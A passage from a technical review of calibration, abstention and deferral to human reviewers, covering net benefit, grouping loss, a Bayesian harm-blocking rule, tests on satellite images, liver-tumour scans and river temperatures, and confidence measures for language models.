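With their costs and a reviewer who is right 95% of the time, the threshold for a "safe" prediction rises only from 1% to 1.2%. With a reviewer who is right 70% of the time, it rises to 2.7%. Overconfidence does less damage when the reviewer is less accurate, because the review it prevents would have been less useful. If the stated risk is 0.5% and the true risk is 5%, the excess decision cost falls from 4 to about 1.6 with the 70% reviewer.

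Deferral can lower the expected loss even when it lowers accuracy. For example, if the system's "safe" prediction has a 98% chance of being right and the reviewer is right only 95% of the time, the expected loss is 1.25 with deferral and 2 without it, because the reviewer catches most of the high-loss misses and adds a few low-loss false alarms.

This calculation assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to err on dangerous and safe cases. When 2% of cases are dangerous, a reviewer could be 98% accurate by calling every case safe, and deferring to that reviewer would catch none of the dangerous cases. The reviewer's overall accuracy is therefore not enough to set a deferral threshold.

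Many organisations can do a fixed number of reviews rather than paying for each one. If radiologists can read 100 of 1,000 scans and all errors are equally serious, the system should send them the 100 scans with the highest chance of error, whatever those chances are. Franc and colleagues prove that a score only needs to rank the cases correctly to make this selection. A system that halved the true risk for every scan would select the same 100.

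Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, similarly conclude that recalibration that only rescales confidence does little for a system that abstains, because it rarely changes how the system ranks cases.

With unequal costs, however, the system has to rank cases by how much a review would save. A "safe" prediction with a 2% chance of error should be reviewed before a "danger" prediction with a 30% chance, because its expected cost is 2 rather than 0.9. Overconfidence can also change the order if it affects only some cases. If a model is overconfident only on scans from an unfamiliar scanner, those scans move down the list and may never reach a radiologist. Even a correct order does not show whether 100 reviews are enough. If a change in the patient population doubled every risk, the system would select the same scans for review, but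 the error rate among the rest would double.

### Net benefit

Medical statisticians evaluate decisions about tests and treatments with **net benefit**:

net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients, and t is the risk threshold for treatment. TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, the treated patients with and without the condition. A threshold of 20% gives a weight of 1/4, so one true positive offsets four false positives. A threshold of 1% gives 1/99, which matches the values used above, where reviewing a dangerous case saves 99 and reviewing a safe one wastes 1.

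A model should do at least as well as the two policies that need no model: treating nobody, which has a net benefit of zero, and treating everybody. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, gives exact conditions for this:

- The model beats treating nobody if the event rate among the patients it selects for treatment is above t.
- The model beats treating everybody if the event rate among the patients it leaves untreated is below t.

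The clinic's model meets the first condition because half of the 200 patients it selects for testing have cancer. It fails the second because 5% of the 100 patients it doesn't select have cancer, which is above the 3% threshold. Testing everybody would be better for the clinic than using the model, with a net benefit of 0.330 rather than 0.323.

Hoessly also gives an example from the records of seriously ill hospital patients. At thresholds between about 10% and 23%, a simple model based on age and blood pressure did worse than treating everybody. The conditions hold exactly for whatever data the analyst has, so in a small sample a model can meet or fail them by chance. A model that meets them overall can do worse than a default policy within a subgroup. Net benefit also means little if the threshold does not reflect the harms and benefits of the treatment.

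### Estimates that are too extreme or too moderate

Before Hoessly derived these conditions, Van Calster and Vickers (2015) measured the effect of miscalibration by simulation in *Calibration of risk prediction models*. They created 500,000 patients for each combination of event rate (1%, 20% or 70%) and predictor strength, with AUCs from 0.57 to 0.998. Because they had generated the data, they could calculate every patient's true risk. They then distorted these risks without changing the patients' ranking, making them all too high or too low, too extreme (further from the average than the true risks), or too moderate (closer to it).

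Van Calster and Vickers report that miscalibration always lowered net benefit. This is compatible with the rule that miscalibration is harmless unless it changes a decision, because when risks vary continuously, almost any distortion puts some patients on the wrong side of the threshold. The exception, they note, is a threshold at which the stated risk happens to be correct. The losses were smaller for models that ranked patients better and for thresholds close to the event rate.

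Estimates that were too extreme sometimes made a model worse than a default policy, while estimates that were too moderate never did. The table shows what their distributions imply for an event rate of 20%, an AUC of 0.76 and a threshold of 10%.

| Policy | Net benefit |
|---|---|
| Model with correct risks | 0.126 |
| Model with risks that are too moderate (log-odds compressed by a factor of 2) | 0.118 |
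| Treat everybody | 0.111 |
| Model with risks that are too extreme (log-odds stretched by a factor of 4) | 0.105 |
| Treat nobody | 0 |

Hoessly's second condition explains the difference. Under the extreme model, patients with a stated risk below 10% go untreated, but some of them have a true risk as high as 22%. The untreated patients as a group have an event rate of 10.8%, just above the threshold. With moderate estimates, a patient whose stated risk is below 10% has an even lower true risk, so leaving that patient untreated is correct. Using the moderate model means treating some patients who do not need it, but they would also be treated if everybody were.

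The same happens when the treatment threshold is above the event rate, where treating nobody is the better default. Estimates that are too extreme then lead to treatment for patients whose true risk is below the threshold. The two defaults therefore limit the harm from underconfident estimates but not from overconfident ones.

Van Calster and Vickers found the pattern in real data on testicular cancer. After chemotherapy for cancer that has spread, surgeons often remove lymph nodes that may still contain tumour. If the tissue is benign, the operation has no benefit. Van Calster and Vickers used data from 150 Norwegian patients to build a model that estimates the chance that the tissue is benign, then tested it on 315 patients in Indiana. The tissue was benign in 52% of the Norwegian patients and 27% of the Indiana patients. The AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.77, and the estimates were too extreme.

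In this example the predicted "event" is benign tissue, so treating nobody as benign means operating on everyone. At thresholds between 65% and 90%, using the model was worse than operating on everyone. A cautious surgeon would choose a threshold in this range, omitting the operation only if the tissue was very likely to be benign. The model overstated that likelihood, so some patients would have missed an operation that they should have had by the surgeon's own standard. At thresholds up to 15%, using the model was worse than operating on nobody.

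Recalibration removed the harm at all thresholds, which shows that miscalibration caused it. But the researchers recalibrated the model on the same Indiana data they used to evaluate it, so the result doesn't show how well recalibration would work on new patients. They also cite a prostate cancer study in which one published model underestimated low risks and another overestimated high ones. Each model was worse than a default policy at some thresholds.

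### Calibration for a particular decision

Models that choose between several diagnoses are often calibrated only for the most likely one. Suppose a model identifies some skin lesions as moles with 90% confidence, and 90% of them are moles. It divides the remaining 10% into 1% melanoma and 9% other harmless growths, but in fact 9% of the lesions are melanomas and 1% are other harmless growths. The model's 90% confidence is correct, but a hospital that treats any lesion to which the model assigns more than a 3% chance of melanoma would leave all of these untreated.

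Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, prove that calibrating the top confidence is enough only when the decision-maker loses nothing for a correct label, the same amount for any wrong label, and a fixed amount for answering "I don't know". Chow analysed this situation. A hospital doesn't meet these conditions if missing a melanoma is worse for it than removing a harmless mole, because its loss then depends on which wrong label it receives.

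A proposed alternative is **decision calibration**. A model is decision-calibrated for a set of decision-makers if the average loss each would calculate from the model's probabilities equals the average loss each would actually incur. This must hold for every decision rule that would suit someone in the set. A hospital in the set then knows its average loss in advance and cannot reduce it by switching to a rule designed for another hospital's losses.

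The amount of data needed to guarantee this for every possible decision-maker grows exponentially with the number of diagnoses. Zhao and colleagues show that the amount becomes manageable if each decision-maker has only a few actions to choose from. Their algorithm looks for the way of assigning predictions to actions that produces the largest average errors. It then corrects the predictions assigned to each action by their average error, and repeats until no assignment produces large average errors.

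Zhao and colleagues tested recalibration on images of seven kinds of skin lesion. In an example with two actions, treatment or no treatment, the true loss was generally much greater than the predicted loss before recalibration and almost equal to it afterwards. In a larger test with 500 random loss functions, recalibration improved the decisions themselves only slightly, so its main benefit was a more accurate forecast of losses. They warn that the guarantee applies to the average over a population and not to any individual patient.

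### Errors that cancel within a confidence level

Even a perfectly calibrated probability can group together cases with very different risks. Suppose a model assigns a risk of 0.8% to a thousand cases, and eight of them turn out to be dangerous. The model is calibrated on these cases as a group, but 900 of them have a true risk of 0.3%, and the other 100, which come from an unfamiliar scanner, have a true risk of 5.3%. If a miss costs 100 and a review costs 1, the system decides every case itself, because the expected cost of 0.8 per case is lower than the cost of a review. Reviewing only the 100 high-risk cases would reduce the average cost to 0.37. The difference of 0.43 per case comes entirely from the 100 cases on which the model is overconfident.

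The variance of the true risks among cases with the same stated risk is called the **grouping loss**. Perez-Lebel and colleagues use it to divide a model's expected loss into three parts:

expected loss = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

The first two parts are epistemic and the third is aleatoric. For the straight line fitted to a parabola in the previous section, all the epistemic error was grouping loss, because the line was correct on average.

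Recalibration cannot reduce the grouping loss because it changes the stated risk of all thousand cases together. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that a recalibrated model with the right threshold makes the best decisions possible for someone who sees only the stated risk. Better decisions require other information about the case, such as which scanner produced the image.

The effect on decisions is largest when the average risk of a group is close to the threshold. If V is the grouping loss and d is the distance between the group's average risk and the threshold, then with a miss costing 100:

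excess decision cost ≤ 50 × (√(V + d²) − d)

In the example, V is 0.000225 and d is 0.002, so the limit is 0.66 per case, compared with the actual 0.43. If the average risk were far above the threshold, the system would send nearly all cases to review, so the differences in risk between them would matter much less.

Using this formula requires an estimate of V, but nobody observes the true risk of a single case. *Beyond calibration* (2022), an earlier paper from the same group, introduced an estimator and gave examples of accurate, calibrated classifiers with a high grouping loss. The method divides cases with the same stated risk into regions by their features and compares the event rates observed in each region. It misses any variation within a region, so it tends to underestimate the loss. *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models* (Melo, Varoquaux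 and Le Morvan, 2026) has since applied newer estimators to language models.

In the hate speech experiments, the estimate helped predict when a model would benefit from more than recalibration. It explained about half of the variation in the additional gain from methods such as retraining the last layer, while the AUC and the usual calibration measures explained at most a tenth. Perez-Lebel and colleagues also tried recalibrating each region separately, which took less computation than retraining but produced a smaller gain.

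### Acting on the most dangerous plausible theory

That method derives its regions from data, so it cannot separate cases whose differences have not yet shown up in the outcomes. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, consider a system that has several theories of the world, all compatible with the evidence so far. One theory is right, but the system does not know which. If it follows the majority, it can overrule the theory that correctly predicts harm. They propose blocking an action if its chance of harm is too high under any sufficiently plausible theory.

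Suppose three theories remain, and the system may act if the chance of harm is at most 1%.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance of harm under the theory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% |
| B | 28% | 0.2% |
| C | 2% | 20% |

The average chance of harm, weighted by the posterior probabilities, is 0.53%, so a system that used the average would act. The version of the rule for data whose distribution may change ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and those ranked above it. It then uses the highest chance of harm among the theories it has kept. With α = 0.01, theory C stays because its 2% probability is more than a hundredth of the total, and the system blocks the action. With α = 0.05, theory C drops out and the system acts.

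Bengio and colleagues prove that the highest chance of harm among the remaining theories is at least the true one at every step, with probability 1 − δ or more, provided that:

α < δ × prior probability of the true theory

If each theory had a prior probability of one third, α = 0.01 would give a guarantee of about 97%.

This caution can block actions that Chow's rule would allow. If harm has a loss of 100 and a review has a loss of 1, acting has an expected loss of 0.53, so by Chow's rule the system should act. Blocking the action and asking for a review adds 0.47 to the expected loss. This is justified only if the posterior probabilities may be wrong, or if a guarantee about the true theory matters more than the average loss. Where no reviewer is available, blocking the action loses its whole benefit.

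The rule was tested in a simulated game with ten possible actions, in which a reward above a set limit caused an explosion that ended the game. All 1,024 combinations of hidden values were equally likely at the start, so a 95% guarantee would need an α below about 0.00005. In 10,000 games for each setting, a very small α blocked almost every action, which prevented most explosions but also most rewards. An α close to 1 blocked few actions and led to frequent explosions. Values in between gave results similar to using the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

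The proof assumes that the true theory is among the candidates, as it always was among the 1,024 in this game. If the true theory has zero prior probability, no α is small enough for the proof to apply. With independent data from a fixed source, the posterior then concentrates on the candidates closest to the truth, as it does for the misspecified models in the previous section. The highest chance of harm under any of these candidates may be far from the real one.

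The parabola shows how large the difference can be. Suppose all the candidate theories are straight lines, the system has 10,000 measurements between x = −1 and x = 1, and an action at x = 2 causes harm if y is above 3. Every plausible line predicts that y will be close to 1/3, with a standard deviation of about 0.31, so even the highest estimate of the chance of harm is practically zero and the rule would allow the action. But the true average at x = 2 is 4, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so harm is practically certain.

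Adding more kinds of theory makes it more likely that the true one is included. But the prior probabilities must sum to one, so a larger set usually leaves less for the true theory. The same guarantee then needs a smaller α, so the system will block more safe actions. Bengio and colleagues list limiting this excess caution as an open problem. They also suggest looking for bounds that need only partial explanations of the data, which might remove the need for a single theory that is correct about everything.

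## Tests on recorded data: abstention and deferral when conditions change

Researchers can test an uncertainty estimate by running a trained model on stored data with known answers. To change the conditions, they corrupt the data or use data from another site, leaving the model as it is. They then rank the cases by the model's confidence, let the model decide those with the highest confidence, and count its errors.

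Tests on recorded data measure how much abstention or deferral reduces a system's errors. Suppose a system at its home hospital would be wrong on 10% of cases if it decided them all, but is wrong on only 2% of the cases it does decide. If those figures are 40% and 39% at another hospital, abstaining or deferring gives almost no protection there. The test cannot show whether anyone would be harmed, because nobody acts on the predictions. In practice, a doctor might notice that a scan is unusable, or might miss what the model missed. Most of these studies simulate the reviewer or assume the reviewer is always right.

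*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), by Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, was an early large test of this kind, using images, text and advertising data. Confidence became less reliable with every method tested as conditions moved further from the training data. Temperature scaling worked well on unchanged data but often failed when conditions changed moderately. Ensembles were the most reliable under changed conditions.

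### Satellite images under cloud

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran a similar test on 16 image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. Eight were trained on satellite or aerial images and seven on ordinary photographs, and one used random filters. The researchers kept each encoder fixed and trained a linear classifier on its output, using four datasets with 10 to 45 classes. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity.

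On clean images, the average accuracy was 0.84 and the ECE was below 0.04. Under the heaviest cloud, which covered the whole image, accuracy fell to 0.15 and the ECE rose to about 0.50, so the average confidence may have been as high as 0.65. Much of the lost accuracy was unavoidable because cloud hides the ground, but the overconfidence was a separate failure. A calibrated classifier with the same accuracy would have had an average confidence of 0.15, low enough for a system to decline nearly every image.

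To test abstention, Lehmann and colleagues removed the 10% of images with the lowest confidence and measured the gain in accuracy on the rest. The gain shrank towards zero as the cloud thickened, and they conclude that abstention cannot avoid confident errors. But this measure exaggerates the failure, because at an accuracy of 0.15, removing 10% of the images raises accuracy to only 0.167 even if every removed image was misclassified.

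Their other measure does not depend on a single level of coverage. It averages the selective risk over all levels and subtracts the average that a perfect ordering would give, with all errors removed first. For a random ordering, this excess is −a × ln(a), where a is the accuracy. Comparing the two gives the share of the possible gain that the model's confidence achieves:

share of possible gain = 1 − excess with the model's ordering / excess with a random ordering

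| Condition | Accuracy | Largest possible gain from removing 10% | Excess, model's ordering | Excess, random ordering | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.038 | 0.15 | 74% |
| Cloud, level 3 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.187 | 0.37 | 49% |
| Cloud, level 5 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.201 | 0.28 | 29% |

The random-ordering figures use the average accuracy across encoders and datasets, so the shares are upper limits. Confidence became a much worse guide to errors, though probably not a useless one. But a better ordering would have helped little under the heaviest cloud, because a system that always keeps 90% of cases will make mostly wrong decisions if only 15% of its predictions are right. A system can decline most images only if its confidence falls along with its accuracy.

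An engineer could not have found the safest encoder by testing on clean images. The correlation between the encoders' calibration rankings on clean images and under level 3 cloud was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Encoders trained on satellite images were as well calibrated as the others on clean images, but at level 3 their average ECE was 0.40, compared with 0.24 for those trained on photographs.

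Lehmann and colleagues suggest an explanation. When they corrupted an image, the output of the satellite-trained encoders changed less than that of the other group, although it lost just as much of the information needed for the task. The linear classifier therefore received nearly the same input as for the uncorrupted image and gave a similar confidence. They present this as a hypothesis, because the two groups also differ in size and architecture. The output of one satellite-trained encoder, Panopticon, changed little under corruption, but Panopticon was less overconfident than the rest of its group.

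They also tried three repairs on the same images:

- **Temperature scaling**, fitted on 400 clean images, left the satellite-trained encoders' ECE at 0.40 under level 3 cloud. For those trained on photographs, it rose from 0.24 to 0.25.
- **Ensembles** of five linear classifiers reduced the average ECE at level 3 from about 0.33 to 0.30. Under the heaviest cloud, the ECE of an encoder called OLMo-Base fell from 0.62 to 0.44, but that of another, Prithvi, rose by 0.03.
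- **A Gaussian process**, which gives a probability distribution over possible functions instead of a single one, roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud at similar accuracy. On clean images, it tripled the ECE from 0.036 to 0.108.

The ensemble test was weak because all five members used the same encoder and shared its errors. Fully separate networks might do better. Whether the Gaussian process is worth using depends on how often the images are cloudy and where the decision threshold lies. The ECE cannot be used to decide this, as the previous section explained. Lehmann and colleagues also note that their corruptions only approximate real changes and that they did not retrain any encoder.

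### Liver tumours at other hospitals

In *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, Kutlu, Çolak and Akbulut (2026) trained three kinds of network to outline liver tumours on CT scans from 103 patients who had all received the same type of treatment. They then tested the networks under a real change in conditions, using 133 scans from two other datasets. They scored each outline with the Dice coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect match with the expert's outline and 0 for no overlap.

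The best network's average score fell from 0.69 on patients from the original dataset to 0.37 on the larger of the other two datasets, which had 118 scans. The main reason was tumour size. Only 2% of the training patients had less than 5 millilitres of tumour, compared with 31% in the larger dataset. The networks completely missed the tumour in 61% to 76% of such patients.

The table shows how often each network failed completely on the 118 scans. It also shows the highest tumour probability each network gave anywhere in a failed scan, averaged over its failed scans.

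| Network | Complete failures | Failures with no tumour outlined | Average highest tumour probability in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 34 | 22 | 41% |
| State-space | 37 | 20 | 44% |
| Transformer | 26 | 0 | 98% |

On the smaller dataset, the averages were 46%, 28% and 98%. A network outlines a tumour only where the probability is above 50%, so when it outlines nothing, its maximum is 50% or lower. Kutlu and colleagues describe the first two networks as hesitant when wrong, but a low tumour probability everywhere in a patient who has a tumour is itself a confident error. The transformer instead marked tumours in the wrong place. In one patient with a large liver tumour, it outlined the spleen, with a maximum probability of 99.9%.

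To test deferral, the researchers ranked the scans by confidence, measured as the average probability within the outlined area, and gave empty results a confidence of zero. Sending the 30% of scans with the lowest confidence to a radiologist raised the convolutional network's score on the rest from 0.37 to 0.52 and reduced the share of complete failures from 29% to 7%. Removing the empty results accounted for a little over half of the gain in the score.

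This rule would work less well in a clinic. The study left out scans without a tumour, but an empty result is correct for a healthy liver. A hospital that used the rule would send radiologists every scan that the network had correctly found to be free of tumours.

Deferral helped the transformer less. Its score reached only 0.39 when it decided half of the scans, compared with 0.63 for the convolutional network. Kutlu and colleagues attribute the difference to the transformer's overconfidence, but their figures suggest that poor outlines were the main cause, since even a perfect ordering of the scans would not have helped the transformer much more. By the measure used above for the satellite images, taken over coverages from 30% to 100%, ordering the scans by confidence achieved 79% of the possible gain for the transformer, 90% for the convolutional network and 88% for the state-space network.

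These shares are higher than under heavy cloud, probably because the scans varied in difficulty, whereas heavy cloud made nearly every image hard. Large tumours were still easy to outline, so confidence could separate them from small ones.

A threshold chosen at one site did not give the same coverage at another. The researchers set each network's threshold so that it would decide 70% of scans in the smaller dataset, then applied that threshold to the larger one. The convolutional network decided 78% and the state-space network 83%, so more failures got through than intended. The transformer decided 41%, which would have almost doubled the radiologists' workload. The smaller dataset had only 15 scans, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

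Combining the three architectures did not help either. The best combination scored 0.364 on the larger dataset, compared with 0.366 for the convolutional network alone. All three had been trained on almost no small tumours, and they mostly failed on the same scans. Different architectures therefore did not give the ensemble the independent errors it needs.

### Unequal effects of abstention

Abstention affects some patients more than others. When the convolutional network decided 70% of the scans, it deferred the scans of about 23 of the 37 patients with less than 5 millilitres of tumour, but only 12 of the other 81. Patients with small tumours therefore benefit most if a radiologist then finds the tumours, and are harmed most if abstention means a long wait or no answer at all.

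Abstention can also make a system less accurate for a group of patients. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested models on five image and text datasets, including chest X-rays. Average accuracy rose as the models abstained more, but the gaps between groups often widened, and accuracy fell in some groups.

This can happen when a model relies on a cue that is misleading for one group. In an invented example, two groups have 100 patients each, and the model abstains on the 50 patients in each group for whom its predictions are least confident.

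| Group | Correct among the confident half | Correct among the other half | Accuracy without abstention | Accuracy with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue is reliable | 48 of 50 | 42 of 50 | 90% | 96% |
| Cue is misleading | 15 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 40% | 30% |

In the second group, the model is most confident where the cue is strongest, which is also where it is most often wrong.

The gap between the groups widens from 50 to 66 percentage points. Overall accuracy also falls slightly, from 65% to 63%, because the two groups are the same size. If the first group were nine times as large as the second, overall accuracy would rise from 85% to 89%, which would hide the loss in the second group.

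Jones and colleagues proved that, for certain symmetric distributions of confidence, abstention raises accuracy in groups where the model is more than 50% accurate without it and lowers accuracy in groups where the model is less than 50% accurate. When the researchers first trained models to have similar accuracy in every group, abstention improved every group's accuracy. They defined groups by the correct label together with a feature that often accompanies it, so the results do not show directly how abstention affects patients of different sex or ethnicity.

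### Handing over days on a river

A system could also defer cases that look unlike its training data, however confident it is. Yu and colleagues tested this in their study of river temperatures, the source of the penalties used with Chow's rule in the previous section (100 for a missed danger, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review). Water above 18°C can harm salmon. An ensemble predicted from weather and river flow whether the Columbia River at The Dalles would exceed that temperature on each day from August to November. The researchers trained it on data from before 2011 and tested it on 1,208 days from 2015 onwards, and it was right on 92.7% of them.

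| Policy | Days reviewed | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Review every day | 100% | 1.000 |
| No review, but a threshold adjusted for the unequal costs | 0% | 0.596 |
| Error estimator with six kinds of signal | 44% | 0.567 |
| Chow's rule with the ensemble's own probabilities | 31% | 0.416 |

The error estimator combined the ensemble's confidence with other signals, such as the disagreement between members and the distance from the training data. It ranked errors better than confidence alone (AUC 0.889 versus 0.869), but it cost more, mostly because it sent more predictions to review. A "safe" prediction should go to review if its chance of error is above 1%, and the researchers had only about 98 errors from which to learn such small risks.

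The comparison depends on very few events. With a perfect reviewer, the remaining cost comes from errors on days without review, and it is small enough that each policy can have missed at most one warm day. Two more misses under Chow's rule would have given it the higher cost.

Chow's rule did much worse with a classifier that the researchers had deliberately made overconfident. Its cost was 1.478 a day, higher than that of reviewing every day, while the error estimator's cost was 0.566. Across 12 other classifiers, the error estimator beat Chow's rule on six. A simpler method, which only recalibrated the confidence separately for each predicted class, also beat Chow's rule on six. These two methods had almost the same average cost, so most of the benefit seems to come from correcting the probabilities.

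Yu and colleagues then applied the ensemble to ten other river stations without retraining it. The ensemble was wrong on 34% to 83% of days, but Chow's rule sent only 8% to 36% of days to review and did not have the lowest loss at any station. The distance detector classified every day at every station as outside the range of the training data, so it sent every day to review, at a loss of 1 a day. This was the lowest loss of the tested policies at eight of the ten stations.

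That result assumes a perfect reviewer with unlimited time. If the reviewer were right 95% of the time and one day in five were too warm, reviewing everything would cost 2.12 a day by the formula in the previous section. Several stations had no days above 18°C in these months, so always predicting "safe" would have cost nothing at those stations.

The detector was of little use when the researchers limited reviews to a fixed share of days, because it had flagged every day and could not rank them by importance. The average cost was 1.865 without review. When a 95% accurate reviewer checked half of the days, it fell to 1.773 with their system and 1.778 with Chow's rule.

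### Learning to defer

Chow's rule selects which cases a finished classifier should hand over. In **learning to defer**, engineers train the classifier and the deferral rule together, using records of what human experts decided. The system must then also estimate the chance that the expert will be right. If that estimate is too high, the system may hand over cases it would have decided better itself.

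A method that Mozannar and Sontag introduced in 2020 treats "defer" as an additional class. With ideal training, the probability s that the network gives this class is related to the expert's accuracy a:

s = a / (1 + a), so a = s / (1 − s)

An expert who is always right corresponds to s = 0.5, but the network can output 0.6, which would imply an accuracy of 150%. Verma and Nalisnick pointed out this problem in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022). Their alternative trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class and another for deferral, which keeps the estimated accuracy between 0 and 1. In their tests, it was better calibrated and about as accurate overall. Cao, Mozannar and colleagues showed in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (2023) that a network with one shared set of probabilities can also give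 valid estimates if the loss treats "defer" differently from the other classes.

These methods learn from particular experts and cases, so their estimates can become wrong when either changes. Yu and colleagues tested simplified versions of the 2020 and 2022 methods on the river data, training only the deferral part and simulating experts who were right 90% of the time. At The Dalles, the two versions cost 1.048 and 1.310 a day, more than reviewing every day. The one-vs-all version had the lowest cost of any policy at two of the other stations. It also had the lowest average cost when a 95% accurate reviewer checked 30% of days. Because the classifier stayed fixed, these results provide little evidence of how well full joint training would work.

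### Conformal prediction for decisions

For a yes-or-no outcome, conformal prediction gives a set that can contain "disease", "no disease", both or neither. A system can act when the set contains one label and defer otherwise. The usual guarantee holds only on average, so a rare class can still have many errors.

Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, measured how often conformal prediction sets contained the correct label on 15 datasets, including medical, financial and industrial records. The target was 90% of all cases, but on average the sets contained the correct label for only 30.5% of the rare cases.

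In data on the air pressure systems of heavy trucks, this share fell to 0.8% with one type of model. Only 1.7% of those trucks had the failure in question, so the method could reach 90% overall while missing nearly all the failures.

The remedy is to set the margin separately for each class. This raised the figure for rare cases to 92.2%, but it also raised the share of cases deferred from 12.5% to 38.3%. If these averages applied to 1,000 patients, 50 of them ill, the ordinary method could miss up to 35 of the ill patients and the class-by-class method up to 4. The class-by-class method would require about 258 more reviews, or roughly eight for each additional ill patient found. Singh and colleagues' cost figures are hard to use because they report both 0.340 and 0.510 for the same policy without deferral.

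These failures occurred without any change in conditions. When conditions do change, the overall guarantee no longer holds because old and new cases are not exchangeable. Suppose 10% of patients are ill, and the sets contain the correct label for 30.5% of ill patients and 96.6% of healthy ones, for 90% coverage overall. If the share of ill patients rises to 30%, overall coverage falls to 77%.

The class-by-class guarantee still holds under this change, because it does not depend on how common each class is. But it does require new ill patients to resemble those in the calibration data. In the liver study they did not, because the tumours outside the original dataset were much smaller. Even when the guarantee holds, the number of missed patients grows as the disease becomes more common.

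Conformal methods can also assess a decision directly. *Conformalized Decision Risk Assessment* (Zhou, Orfanoudaki and Zhu, 2025) proposes CREDO, which estimates the chance that a proposed decision will turn out to be the best one. The estimate is meant to err on the low side.

Suppose upgrading an electricity substation is the best decision if more than 100 solar panels are connected next month. CREDO draws possible outcomes from a predictive model. A draw of 130 is 30 above the limit. The method then checks how far earlier draws were from the real outcomes. If 80 of 100 earlier draws were within 30 panels of the real outcome, the draw of 130 counts as 80/101, or 0.79. A draw of 90 is below the limit and counts as 0. The average of the two is 0.40, while counting each draw above the limit as 1 would give 0.50.

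Zhou and colleagues tested CREDO with a misspecified model. The real outcomes came from two clusters with probabilities of 40% and 60%, but the model had them reversed. Counting draws overstated the chance that one of the decisions was best, but CREDO did not.

A simple example contradicts their theorem that, averaged over cases and calibration datasets, CREDO never overstates the chance that a decision is best if the data are exchangeable. Suppose a decision is best only if the outcome is above 0, but the real outcome is always −1, so the decision is never best. A wrong model draws −1 half of the time and +1 the other half, so half of its calibration errors are 0 and half are 2. A draw of +1 is 1 above the limit, and half of the calibration errors are smaller than that, so it counts as about 0.5. A draw of −1 counts as 0. The average over all draws is about 0.25, although the true chance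 is zero.

The proof assumes that the confidence given to a draw is independent of that draw's error. In this example, only the wrong draws receive any confidence. CREDO still halves the overstatement compared with counting draws, but it does not guarantee protection against every misspecified model.

The chance that a decision is best is also an incomplete guide, because it ignores the size of the losses. Sending a patient home may have a 95% chance of being the best decision and still be the wrong choice if the patient would die without treatment in the other 5% of cases. Zhou and colleagues did not test CREDO on data from changed conditions. If the model's errors were larger at a new site, the old calibration errors would be too small and CREDO would assign too much confidence to each draw.

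## Tests of language models: confident errors and failures to abstain

A language model answers in text, which doesn't come with a single built-in estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. Engineers use several substitute measures, and each can be high when the answer is wrong.

### Ways of measuring confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the **token probabilities** of an answer gives the probability of that exact wording, not the probability that the answer is true. Suppose a model gives a total probability of 60% to the correct answer, split evenly between six phrasings, and 40% to a wrong answer with only one phrasing. The wrong phrasing is then four times as likely as any correct one. Some services also withhold token probabilities. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi,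 Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five models through a cloud service that did not return them, so it had to judge confidence from the wording of the answers.

An engineer can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works with any model, but the model generates the percentage as text, and it need not match how often the model is right. Models also tend to reuse a few values. In a test described below, Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five values across 750 clinical cases, so a hospital would have had very few thresholds to choose from.

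Another method is to ask the same question several times and measure the **agreement between answers**. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different dates, all wrong. The disagreement would have shown that the model was guessing. But a model can also repeat the same mistake, just as the members of an ensemble can share one. In the breast-pathology study described below, Grok 4.2 called nearly every image malignant on each of five attempts, although more than half were benign.

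Disagreement among a model's answers is also a poor sign of ignorance when a question has more than one reasonable answer. A model that predicts heads for half of all coin tosses has the right probability, but its answers vary as much as those of a model guessing at a fact. *Entropy Is Not Enough* tested current uncertainty estimators on two sets of questions with known answer probabilities, and found that the estimators work well only when a question has one reasonable answer.

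### Randomness and ignorance in a conversation

Suppose a vet prescribes a dog 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks a chatbot how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. The uncertainty about the dose seems aleatoric because more training data would not tell the model the weight, but it also seems epistemic because the owner could remove it by answering one question.

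Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large Language Model Agents*, argue that the usual definitions of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty contradict each other and lose their meaning in conversations with a language model. They also report rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 between estimates of the two, so in practice the estimates carry nearly the same information. They propose instead studying uncertainty that comes from what the user left out, follow-up questions that reduce it, and ways of expressing uncertainty in words as well as numbers.

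*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) keeps the word "epistemic" but widens it beyond uncertainty about a model's weights. It builds on a Bayesian framework for choosing experiments, in which uncertainty matters because some action could reduce it. Uncertainty about the dog's weight would count as epistemic, because the chatbot can ask for it.

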